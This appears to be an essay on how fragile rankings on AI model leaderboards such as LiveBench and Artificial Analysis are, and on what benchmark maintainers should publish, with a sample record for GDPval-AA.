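In December 2025, 84 of the 190 model pairs on LiveBench were fragile. The most common failure was a low win rate. In 39% of pairs, the model with the higher average won on no more than 60% of the tasks. The top model led the second by 1.04 points.

Using more tasks didn't reduce the share of fragile pairs, which stayed about the same when Oh cut HELM MMLU from 57 subjects to as few as seven. The share was highest among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim a record.

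These results don't imply that 44% of LiveBench's rankings are wrong. Any leaderboard with many similar models has many close pairs, which tend to fail such tests. A model may also have a higher average because it excels at a few important tasks, which is a real advantage for someone who needs those tasks done. The thresholds are also conventions, although Oh found that more than half of the pairs on each of the ten leaderboards stayed fragile even under the most lenient threshold tested. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives 39% to 46% for four of the leaderboards, so the table's shares are safer to cite.

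The same reasoning applies to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on v5. Opus is 4 points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, and each test has a weight of 15%. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap would have changed by 1.2 points, enough to erase Opus's 1-point lead. The scores therefore support the claim that Opus 5.5 ranked first when v5.0 came out, but not that it was the best model. The date matters because Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a day later that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead.

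### What maintainers should record

Readers can make these checks only if maintainers publish the necessary details. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. They cover the evaluation's context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judging procedure and the checks on the results.

Chehbouni and colleagues' most useful recommendations for comparing scores concern the judging procedure. They ask for the judge's family, version, size, settings and date of access, because naming only "ChatGPT" isn't enough. They also ask for the full prompts, the method of turning the judge's replies into a final score, and the cost of the judging, which is missing from the GDP.pdf figures.

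Other questions cover how the maintainers tested the judge's validity and reliability, which setups they tried before choosing one, and whether they report unaveraged results. If the evaluation keeps changing, they should state how they plan to maintain or retire it. Chehbouni and colleagues particularly warn against assuming that a judge that worked in one study will work on a new task.

They based the list on earlier research about good measurement and designed it around summarization, safety training and data labeling. The paper doesn't include an experiment on whether completing the cards leads to better evaluations. The list also has no questions about rating anchors or the contestants' harness, so the maintainers of a living benchmark need to add those. For GDPval-AA, a short record could look like this:

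| Record | Entry for GDPval-AA |
|---|---|
| Version and date | v2.1, introduced in September 2026 |
| Items | 220 tasks from OpenAI's public GDPval dataset |
| Judges | GPT-5.6 Sol (medium), Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) or Claude Opus 5 (high), one per match |
| Harness and limits | Stirrup, up to 250 turns |
| Effort | The reasoning setting of each contestant, next to its score |
| Anchor | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 |
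| Calculation | Crowd-BT ratings from all pairwise comparisons |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each rating |

Artificial Analysis already publishes most of this. When a version changes, it would help readers most if it also published each model's score immediately before and after the change, and noted whether the maintainers reran the model, regraded its stored answers or kept its old result. Anyone who republishes scores can avoid mixing versions the way Raschka's gallery does. It stores the date and version with each score, and if an update fails, the program stops instead of presenting old results as new.
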